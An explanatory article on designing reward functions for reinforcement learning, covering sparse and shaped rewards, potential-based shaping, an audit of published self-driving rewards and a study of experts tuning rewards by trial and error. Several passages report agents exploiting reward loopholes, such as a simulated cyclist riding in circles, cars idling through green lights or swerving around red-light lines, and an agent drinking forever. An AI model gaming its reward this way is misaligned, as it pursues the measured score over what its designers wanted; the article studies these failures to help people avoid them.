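# Reward functions for reinforcement learning: the cost of writing them by hand and the early attempts to automate the work

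## What a reward function does, and why the obvious one is often hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a road or a table with a robot arm. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than being shown the right move, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and the agent learns to do whatever that rule rewards. Usually a person has to write it, turning an intention like "stack the cubes" or "drive well" into a formula, which is slower and more error-prone than it sounds. Researchers have tried to avoid this work by inferring the rule from demonstrations, by searching for it automatically and, more recently, by having language models write it as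 a program.

### States, policies and returns

At each time step the agent observes the state, written s. For a robot arm that might be the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of the objects in reach. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the reward function returns a number r. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training usually runs in episodes, each one a single attempt with a beginning and an end, and the agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

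```
return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …
```

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Many algorithms learn by estimating Q from experience and then choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher Q for any action in any state.

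The designer uses a task metric to judge whether the trained agent does what they want, and this metric may differ from the reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target. Their metric counted an episode as a success if the box finished within 7 cm of the target. The reward was a separate rule that produced a number at every step, and they tried several such rules, with very different results on the same metric.

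### Four rewards for stacking a cube

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a system in which a language model writes the reward program, includes a small task that makes the main kinds of reward easy to compare. In this task, called Stack Cube, a robot arm must pick up cube A and place it on cube B. The task is complete when A is on top of B and still, and the gripper has let go. The most obvious reward function gives a reward only when all these conditions are met.

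```
reward = 1 if on_top(A, B) and still(A) and not grasped(A) else 0
```

This is a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere and positive only in the rare event of success. A dense reward gives an informative number at most steps. The simplest dense reward for this task is the negative of the distance cube A still has to travel.

```
reward = −distance(A, top_of_B)
```

Now the agent can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But the reward does not change until the arm moves the cube, so it does not help the agent learn the first part of the job, getting the gripper to cube A. Designers therefore add more terms to the reward function.

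```
reward = −w1·distance(gripper, A) − w2·distance(A, top_of_B)
```

This is still a fixed-form dense reward, meaning that its value changes from step to step but its formula does not. (Xie and colleagues call this "unshaped" and "constant".) Somebody has to choose the weights w1 and w2, which is harder than it looks. Andrychowicz and colleagues point to a brick-stacking system that Popov and colleagues built in 2017, whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that all needed careful weighting. The reward also has a structural problem, since neither term rewards the gripper for letting go at the end.

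A staged reward changes its formula with the phase of the task, usually through if-else conditions:

```
if success:             reward = 5
else if not grasped(A): reward = near(gripper, A)
else:                   reward = near(gripper, A) + 1 + near(A, top_of_B)
```

The function near(x, y) is 1 − tanh(5 × distance in metres), which is 1 at contact, about 0.54 at ten centimetres and nearly 0 at half a metre. While the gripper is empty, the agent earns reward only for approaching cube A. Once it grasps the cube, it gets a bonus and can earn reward for carrying the cube to B.

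These three lines condense a first draft from the Stack Cube experiments. Even with the stages written, the draft was not good enough, because the trained robot put A on B and did not let go. A likely reason is that holding the cube in place earns about 3 per step, but if the cube shifts for a moment after the gripper opens, the reward falls to about 1 before the robot gets the 5 for success.

The stages do seem to matter, though. Xie and colleagues took expert-written rewards for six manipulation tasks, deleted every if-else statement and kept the plain sum of terms. On lifting a cube, moving a cube to a target and turning a faucet, policies trained on these flattened rewards did about as well as policies trained on one set of rewards written by the language model. The flattened rewards failed on the three harder tasks.

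### When every attempt scores the same

People go to this effort, even though the sparse reward is one line long and matches the task metric exactly, because the agent has to succeed by accident before it can learn anything from the sparse reward. A learning algorithm compares outcomes, so if every episode returns zero, every estimate of Q settles at the same number and no action looks better than any other. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) says the agent needs to encounter enough variability in its rewards, which random exploration is unlikely to uncover when the goal is hard to reach. For example, a robot arm moving at random will practically never grasp a cube, carry it to another cube, set it down and let go.

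Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem that isolates the difficulty. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target string. It receives −1 for every step that does not produce the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so in practice the agent will only ever receive −1. A standard algorithm, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q), solved the problem only up to 13 bits. They argue that methods that push an agent towards unfamiliar states do not help here, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

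A dense reward equal to the negative squared distance to the target string would fix the toy problem. "Hindsight Experience Replay" aims for a method that needs no knowledge of the task, so it keeps the reward rule and changes the goal after the episode. If a robot arm is supposed to push a box 30 cm and the box stops after 10 cm, every step counts as a failure under the intended goal, but the episode is still a good example of how to push a box 10 cm.

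To use that, the method makes the goal an input to the policy alongside the state. During an episode, the agent pursues its assigned goal g. Afterwards, the algorithm stores each step twice in a memory called the replay buffer, first with g and the reward earned, then with g replaced by a goal the episode did reach, such as the final position of the box. It recomputes the reward for the new goal, so the second copy of the episode contains a success. Training then uses both copies. The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the box responds to a push. The method requires an "off-policy" algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

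With this change, the deep Q-network handled strings of up to 50 bits. The results with the simulated arm are more convincing. It had three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. The reward was −1 until the object was within tolerance of the goal. The baseline algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting rare states produced only some progress on sliding. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes per step. Sliding came close to perfect only with goals chosen this way.

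For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because at first they could not train any policy otherwise. This fits the logic of the method, since if the arm never touches the box during an episode, the policy can learn only that an untouched box stays where it is. They later found that placing some of the goals on the table, instead of always in the air, also worked. On a physical robot, the trained policy first succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to the observations, though five trials is a small sample.

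*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers the control of industrial processes, still devotes a section to the method as a remedy for sparse rewards. But the method only works for tasks in which one can look at any state, name a goal that the state satisfies, and recompute the reward for that goal. It suits a task like "put the object there" but not "drive smoothly without annoying anyone", because a jerky drive doesn't demonstrate anything that somebody might have wanted.

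### Shaping, and how it goes wrong

The older and more general remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning on top of those that measure the task itself. Expert-written dense rewards contain a lot of it. Shaping works by changing what the agent learns to maximize, which can also make an unintended behaviour earn the most reward.

A corridor shows how little it takes. The goal lies four steps ahead, pays 1 and ends the episode. To help the agent along, the designer adds 0.1 for each step towards the goal, with no charge for steps away from it. With γ = 0.99, compare walking to the goal with stepping forward and back forever:

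```
walk to the goal:  0.1·(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) + 0.99³·1  ≈ 1.36
forward and back:  0.1·(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²)  ≈ 5.0
```

Pacing up and down earns more than three times as much as walking to the goal, so an agent that learns well will never get there, and a better learning algorithm only makes this more certain. The designer would have to cut the bonus from 0.1 to about 0.02 to make walking to the goal the better choice, but would see nothing suspicious about 0.1 when reading the reward function. Reward misdesign means writing a reward whose best policy is not the behaviour the designer wanted.

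In a classic real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and steer to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a passage in which they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle headed towards the goal, so the agent collected the reward again on every lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a soccer example, in which a robot that receives extra reward for getting the ball may get more reward from touching the ball than from scoring.

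Shaping can also fail when there is no loop to exploit. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse success-or-failure reward on their three arm tasks with several formulas based on the distance between object and goal. Neither the baseline algorithm nor the version with hindsight replay solved any of the tasks with these formulas, although hindsight replay had solved all three with the sparse reward. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper to the object did not lead to success either.

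They suggest two causes. The task metric counts only whether the object ends up inside the target radius, and a policy can do well on summed distances without achieving that. A distance reward also punishes every push in the wrong direction, so an agent that cannot yet handle the box precisely may learn to leave it alone, which they saw happen in some runs. They conclude that simple shaping that ignores the particulars of the task does not work well, at least in the forms they tried. They add that a good shaped reward exists for every problem, but designing it can take so much knowledge of the task that scripting the policy directly might be no harder.

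### Adding reward without changing the answer

The corridor and the bicycle share a flaw. Progress earns a payment and losing the same ground costs nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the obvious repair into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any function of the state. On each move from s to s′, add to the true reward

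```
F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Then the optimal policies under the new reward are exactly the optimal policies under the old one.

The reason is a sum that collapses. Take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

```
  [γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀) + γ·Φ(s₁) − γ·Φ(s₁) + γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ²·Φ(s₂) + γ³·Φ(s₃) − …
```

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. After T steps the total is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, the first term approaches 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer removes that term by setting the potential of the final state to 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

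So every policy's value at a state s drops by the same amount: V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and likewise Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for every policy, not just optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the true one. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

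In the corridor example, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps left, so it is −0.4 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.103, close to the old bonus, and stepping back loses 0.096. A round trip still earns about 0.008 after discounting, but this doesn't recreate the old loophole, because pacing forever and walking to the goal each add exactly 0.4 in extra reward. The totals are about 1.37 for walking and 0.40 for pacing, and the difference is the 0.97 that the goal was worth before shaping.

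Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition that neither has this form nor simply rescales the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards without the potential form. The theorem would not have helped with the robot arm, because it covers only what a designer adds to the success reward, and there the distance formulas replaced that reward.

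### What the designer still has to supply

The theorem does not specify which Φ to choose, and the choice determines whether shaping helps. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, every state has an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward, so there is very little left to learn. But anyone who knows V* has already solved the problem, so the practical advice is to use a guess at V* instead.

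In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, which Klassen summarizes, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and each move succeeded with probability 0.8. A reasonable guess at the value of a square is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected, which resembles the stages in the cube reward. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can cut learning time substantially.

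A bad guess for the potential function Φ doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can greatly slow learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for algorithms that keep a table of Q estimates, shaping with Φ produces the same learning updates as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. Earlier analyses that Wiewiora cites found that an agent whose estimates start below their true values may need time exponential in the size of the problem just to find the goal once. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

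It is less clear whether the grid-world gains carry over to large problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the potential form with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. But the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better, which would save a designer some work tuning weights.

A larger limitation is that potential-based shaping doesn't supply the true reward. It preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer started with, even a wrong one. If the success test for the cube task omits the condition that the gripper must let go, a robot that holds the cube forever is optimal, and shaping will help it learn this behavior faster. The error is easy to spot in cube stacking because success depends on a few conditions that anyone can check. A car journey has no such test, because it should be safe, quick,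 comfortable and legal all at once, and whoever writes the reward has to decide how much of one to trade for another.

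## An audit of published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers who train driving agents had settled these trade-offs. The team, based at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, took reward functions from published papers, calculated the returns for a few simple drives, and compared them with what almost anyone would want from a car. In most cases the returns conflicted badly with those preferences.

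### Why a drive is hard to score

A drive has many outcomes that matter. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each one and combine the measurements into one number.

Even measuring how well a car drives is difficult. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route the car has covered. This measure gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips beforehand and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, an afternoon in court or a prison term, which have no common unit. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car was never in danger, and a count of collisions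 would not include that.

One way to combine such things is to give each a value in money. The US Department of Transportation already puts a dollar value on a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020, for decisions that weigh costs against deaths. But Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent on a reward measured in money.

The right weights also depend on whose interests count. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road all have a stake. Their priorities differ between regions, so the same car might need different rewards in different places.

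There is also no accepted test of whether one reward function is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure the fit between a reward and the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers train an agent, watch it drive and consider which term might have caused any behavior they dislike. Regulators' metrics are of limited help. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any moment when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. This metric covers distance and one kind of failure but ignores how difficult the roads were.

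The problem remains when the goal is described in words instead of formulas. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) used pretrained models to compare a traffic scene with a phrase. They argue that "drive safely" is too vague because there are endless ways to be safe, so they rewarded the agent for keeping the scene unlike the phrase "a collision is happening".

### The sample and the eight checks

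The audit covers 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. Knox and colleagues included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues for driving research. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. They applied eight checks to each reward. Most of the checks need only the reward's formula and some arithmetic.

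| Check | What to look for | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving rather than a result, with no argument that they are harmless | a flaw |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse earns a higher return | a flaw |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | a flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained agent misbehaves in a pattern, and the misbehaviour pays | a flaw |
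| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that matters | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward until the agent learned well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | a warning |

### Hints mixed in with the goal

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping. Their rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, to keep its distance from other vehicles or to steer straight, and penalized it for changing lanes or having its turn signal on. These are rules of thumb about good driving, and they are wrong in easily imagined situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

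Any reward term could have this effect. A penalty on fuel use, for example, discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that people actually want to save fuel. If the term is weighted correctly, the penalty for a crash will far outweigh the fuel saved, and where saving fuel does win, the trade is worth making. People don't want lane-centring for its own sake, so an agent gains nothing useful by improving it at the expense of the rest of the drive. Jaritz and colleagues (2018), in one of the audited papers, saw this happen in a racing game. Their cars did not take the best line through the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of it.

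Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but only two of them mentioned it. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or gave a guarantee, such as the one from the potential-based theorem, that the best policy would stay the same. Most also judged their agents by measures other than the return, which they never reported, so a reader who sees frequent collisions cannot tell whether the algorithm learned badly or the reward allowed them.

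The count of 13 involves some judgement, because the boundary is unclear when a paper never states its true reward. Knox and colleagues left out two more papers as arguable. One of these rewarded keeping to the right, which is the law in some US states but only a habit in others.

### When a crash earns more than staying parked

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. The returns can be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine give the crash the higher return.

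The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It pays 1 for every metre of progress, plus 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car is fully on the sidewalk, 2 if it is fully in the other lane and, as Knox and colleagues read the formula, 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage. On a one-kilometre trip with a crash at 60 km/h in the wrong lane, the sum is

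```
crash halfway:  500 + 0.05·60 − 0.00002 − 2  ≈ 501
stay parked:                                      0
full trip:      1000 + 0.05·60               = 1003
```

In a reward by Wang and colleagues (2020), staying parked scored about −3,711 and crashing halfway scored about +175. The parked car lost points at every step for missing its target speed, and running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision, 50 points. Because both outcomes included that penalty, making the collision term ten million times larger would not reverse the order.

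For these calculations, Knox and colleagues left out discounting, assumed that the first half of the drive went perfectly, and used a trip length of one kilometre where a paper gave too little information. They expect that other reasonable assumptions would give the same overall result. One of the seven failing rewards, by Jaritz and colleagues, was written for a racing game and should not be held to the standards of a public road. Without it, six of eight rewards fail.

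Under all of these rewards, a completed trip still earns the most, so an agent that can drive perfectly has no reason to crash. But an agent on a real road can never be sure of arriving, so the ranking of the other two outcomes matters.

### From a preference to a crash rate

To find out how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues borrow a device from utility theory. Suppose that a car which sets off arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, setting off and staying parked have the same expected return. This is the indifference point:

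```
G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1−p)·G(crash)

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))
```

Here G is the return of a trip. For every crash there are p/(1−p) successful trips, and the crashed trip itself adds half a trip length, so

```
km per crash = (p/(1−p) + 0.5) × trip length
```

If the car crashes less often than this, the reward favours driving. If it crashes more often, the reward favours staying parked.

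In this example, a 10 km trip earns a reward of 100, half the trip earns 50, and idling earns 0. With a crash penalty of 150, a crash halfway returns 50 − 150 = −100. The indifference point between driving and idling is a success probability of p = 100/200 = 0.5, which means one successful trip for every crash, or 15 km per crash. This reward passes the preference check because a crash returns less than idling, but it still gives driving a higher expected return than idling when the car crashes on almost every other trip.

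In this example, each kilometre earns a reward of 10, so a crash penalty of C cancels the reward for C/10 km, and the formula reduces to a break-even rate of one crash per C/10 km. A designer who demands 500,000 km per crash therefore needs a penalty of about 5 million, compared with a reward of 100 for completing the trip. Few people would arrive at that ratio by adjusting weights until the numbers looked sensible.

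The two published rewards that passed the preference check do poorly here. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, with a reward of 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. The returns are about 0.8 for success, −1 for idling until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. Trying to cross therefore has the same expected return as idling when the probability of success is p = 0.83, or five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash per 0.11 km.

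LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds (Cai et al., 2019), has the strictest reward in the sample. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed. At the system's average speed, a crash halfway through a trip returns about −2,342, compared with −120 for idling and −31 for success. (The audit's appendix gives −516 for the crash, but the audit's published result is consistent only with −2,342.) The indifference point, where driving and idling have the same expected return, is a success probability of p = 0.96, which on 40-metre trips means one crash per 1.02 km.

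For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. They estimated the crash rate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for sober drivers of that age by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. The human figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

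### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties lenient. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is very large, it correctly learns not to drive. It then stays parked, collects no experience and never improves. In the example above, an agent that crashes once per kilometre would gain 10 and lose 5 million for each kilometre it drove.

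Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty during training. In the example, an agent that drives 100 km between crashes still gains from driving with a penalty of up to 1,000, and the designer can raise the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. The leniency is then temporary shaping, and the final reward is the one the designer meant. They add that a fixed lenient penalty suits the agent at only one stage of training, since a better driver needs a heavier penalty to keep improving. They did not test any of this, and they list a demonstration as future work.

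Later experiments support the worry but do less to test the reply. *DriveMind* (2025) includes baselines whose only reward is a penalty for collisions, and these agents learned to stand still or creep along at close to zero speed. This reward gives no credit for progress, so standing still is optimal however small the penalty. Another baseline, whose reward included a small constant bonus, drove comfortably but often too cautiously because large safety penalties dominated.

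Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a lenient crash penalty in *CaRL* so that an agent early in training would not lose reward by starting to drive. Their reward gives 100 for completing a route, and any collision subtracts 1 and ends the episode. A crash halfway therefore earns about 49 and idling earns 0, so the reward fails the preference check. Even so, on a CARLA benchmark the trained policy had far fewer vehicle collisions (0.36 on the benchmark's scale) than Roach, an earlier system with a more elaborate reward (2.42). The reward deters crashes mainly because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, which works well once the agent can finish.

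### Loopholes and missing terms

A loophole is a way to earn reward that the designer would not want, as when the bicycle rode in circles. Knox and colleagues suggest checking a suspicious habit by comparing the return of the observed drive with that of the same drive with only the habit removed. If the drive with the habit earns more, the reward function is probably the cause. They found no blatant loopholes in the 19 papers, perhaps because designers who tune rewards by trial and error notice and remove them.

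More recently, Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, which rewards the car at every step for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a waiting car collects reward for as long as the light stays red. Some policies learned to wait through the short green phase too and collect more reward during the next red one. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

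Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found another loophole at traffic lights. They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving cars. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction and penalizes cars for crossing it. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes swerved into that lane and drove around the line. They inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this behavior. Most of the rest came from a difference between CARLA's definition of running a light and theirs.

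Missing attributes are harder to notice, because an outcome with no term in the reward doesn't change the total. If a reward includes progress but not the effect on passengers, hard acceleration isn't penalized. The reward used by Sisask and colleagues had no term for giving way to pedestrians. When they staged 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car usually passed behind, but in 15% of the scenes it drove across in front.

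Sisask and colleagues had no reward term for giving way at stop lines either. In 63 scenes, they put two cars on a collision course at a junction, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way when the other car should have. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its yielding behaviour in only one scene. The omission reflects a technical difficulty, since the researchers say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded.

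The opposite error is to count an outcome twice. Suppose one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs. Both include damage to the car, so the damage counts for more than the designer intended. Dropping either term would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and damage to the car, and leaving the last to the repair term.

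### Tuning by trial and error

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and changed the weights or the terms until it was satisfied with the agent's driving.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can fit it to the circumstances of the tuning. A set of weights may work because of a particular algorithm or a short training run, and fail with longer training or in another town. Tuning also distorts comparisons between algorithms, because the one the designer used for tuning has an advantage. When the audit appeared, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on these consequences, and some of them later helped to study them in an experiment with reinforcement-learning experts. They accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms that are separate from the true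 reward, and for correcting the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals more about what the designer wants.

Readers could seldom have checked any of this from the papers. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one, by Liang and colleagues (2018), fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. These details can change what the agent learns. Liang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calculate that under those settings a reward 2.2 seconds away counts for only 10% of its value. With a factor of 0.99, the same drop takes about 23 seconds. Even if the reward function covers junctions, the lower factor gives the car little incentive to prepare for one that it will reach in ten seconds.

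### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews describe much the same practice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards often have poorly formulated terms, lack common standards and don't account for the driving context, and it called for a framework to validate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the typical reward is still a weighted sum, and warns that adding terms makes tuning harder and can give the agent conflicting signals.

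Shaping is also still common. A reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines positive terms for progress and speed with a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. One of the ten closely studied rewards, by Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), scores the car by its distance from a desired speed, position and heading, which are computed by hand-written rules. The audit found that this reward ranked crashing above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues report that the same general design became the dominant one for reinforcement learning in CARLA, including in Roach.

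Their own reward breaks most clearly with that tradition. It gives credit only for the share of the route completed, reduces that credit while the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit, and ends the episode after a serious infraction. The total is capped at 100, so the car gains nothing extra by waiting at a light. They trained with this reward and with Roach's using the same algorithm, and compared the results on CARLA's driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. With 256 samples per learning update, Roach's reward scored 34 and the simple reward 21. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2.

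That collapse is relevant to the objection about cars that refuse to move. On many routes, the agent trained with Roach's reward learned not to drive, because a stationary car in its lane already earns the full reward for position and heading. The shaping caused this without any heavy crash penalty. With far more training data, an agent trained with the simple reward scored 64 points, though a hand-written planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

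Other groups train with many sets of weights instead of one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws the weights at random for each simulated driver and gives them to the policy as an input, and Sisask and colleagues do much the same. This produces a mix of reckless and careful drivers. But somebody still has to choose the weights for the car that will be deployed, so this approach postpones part of the tuning.

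Risk tolerance has hardly changed. Sisask and colleagues give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At their strictest setting, which they used for testing, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. Ignoring some much smaller terms, the break-even rate is one crash per 400 metres, which falls between the rates for the two best rewards in the audit.

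A lenient reward can still produce a safe driver. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025 whose reported distance between incidents was more than 3 million simulated kilometres. An agent that can drive this well gets the highest return by doing so, and the size of the crash penalty has little effect. The penalty becomes important when conditions are too bad for the agent to drive safely. In a snowstorm, a sensible person would leave the car at home, but a reward that breaks even at one crash per 400 metres would still favour setting off.

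## Thirty experts write a reward for one small task

Driving is a hard test of reward design, partly because people disagree about what a good drive is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by using a small game with an exact task metric. The team, several of whom had also worked on the driving audit, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to each write a reward for the game. For 16 of the 30 rewards, the best policy under the reward was not the best under the metric.

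### The game

The game, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it satisfies hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends the agent's thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each later step. Singh, Lewis and Barto used the game in 2009 in an automatic search for rewards.

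The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back. The food and water move to new corners for each training run, so the reward has to work for every placement.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a complete reward function is four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

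```
a = hungry and thirsty        c = sated and thirsty
b = hungry and not thirsty    d = sated and not thirsty
```

The task metric corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. This reward is sparse, but the game is small enough that all the available algorithms could learn from it.

### An hour with each expert

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

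The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, so "expert" overstates the experience of some of them. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, such as the discount factor. They could train agents, look at graphs of the training and watch the results. They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best got another $10.

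The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average. They could not have tried many more in an hour, since training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes in Booth and colleagues' own runs. All but one participant shaped the reward, although nobody needed to.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy and comparing that policy's score on the task metric with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A participant whose training runs happened to use adjacent corners could therefore see the agent do well and submit a reward that failed in other layouts.

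### Scoring states, when the agent adds up rewards

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest a common cause. Twenty-five of the 30 set the numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This participant chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends.

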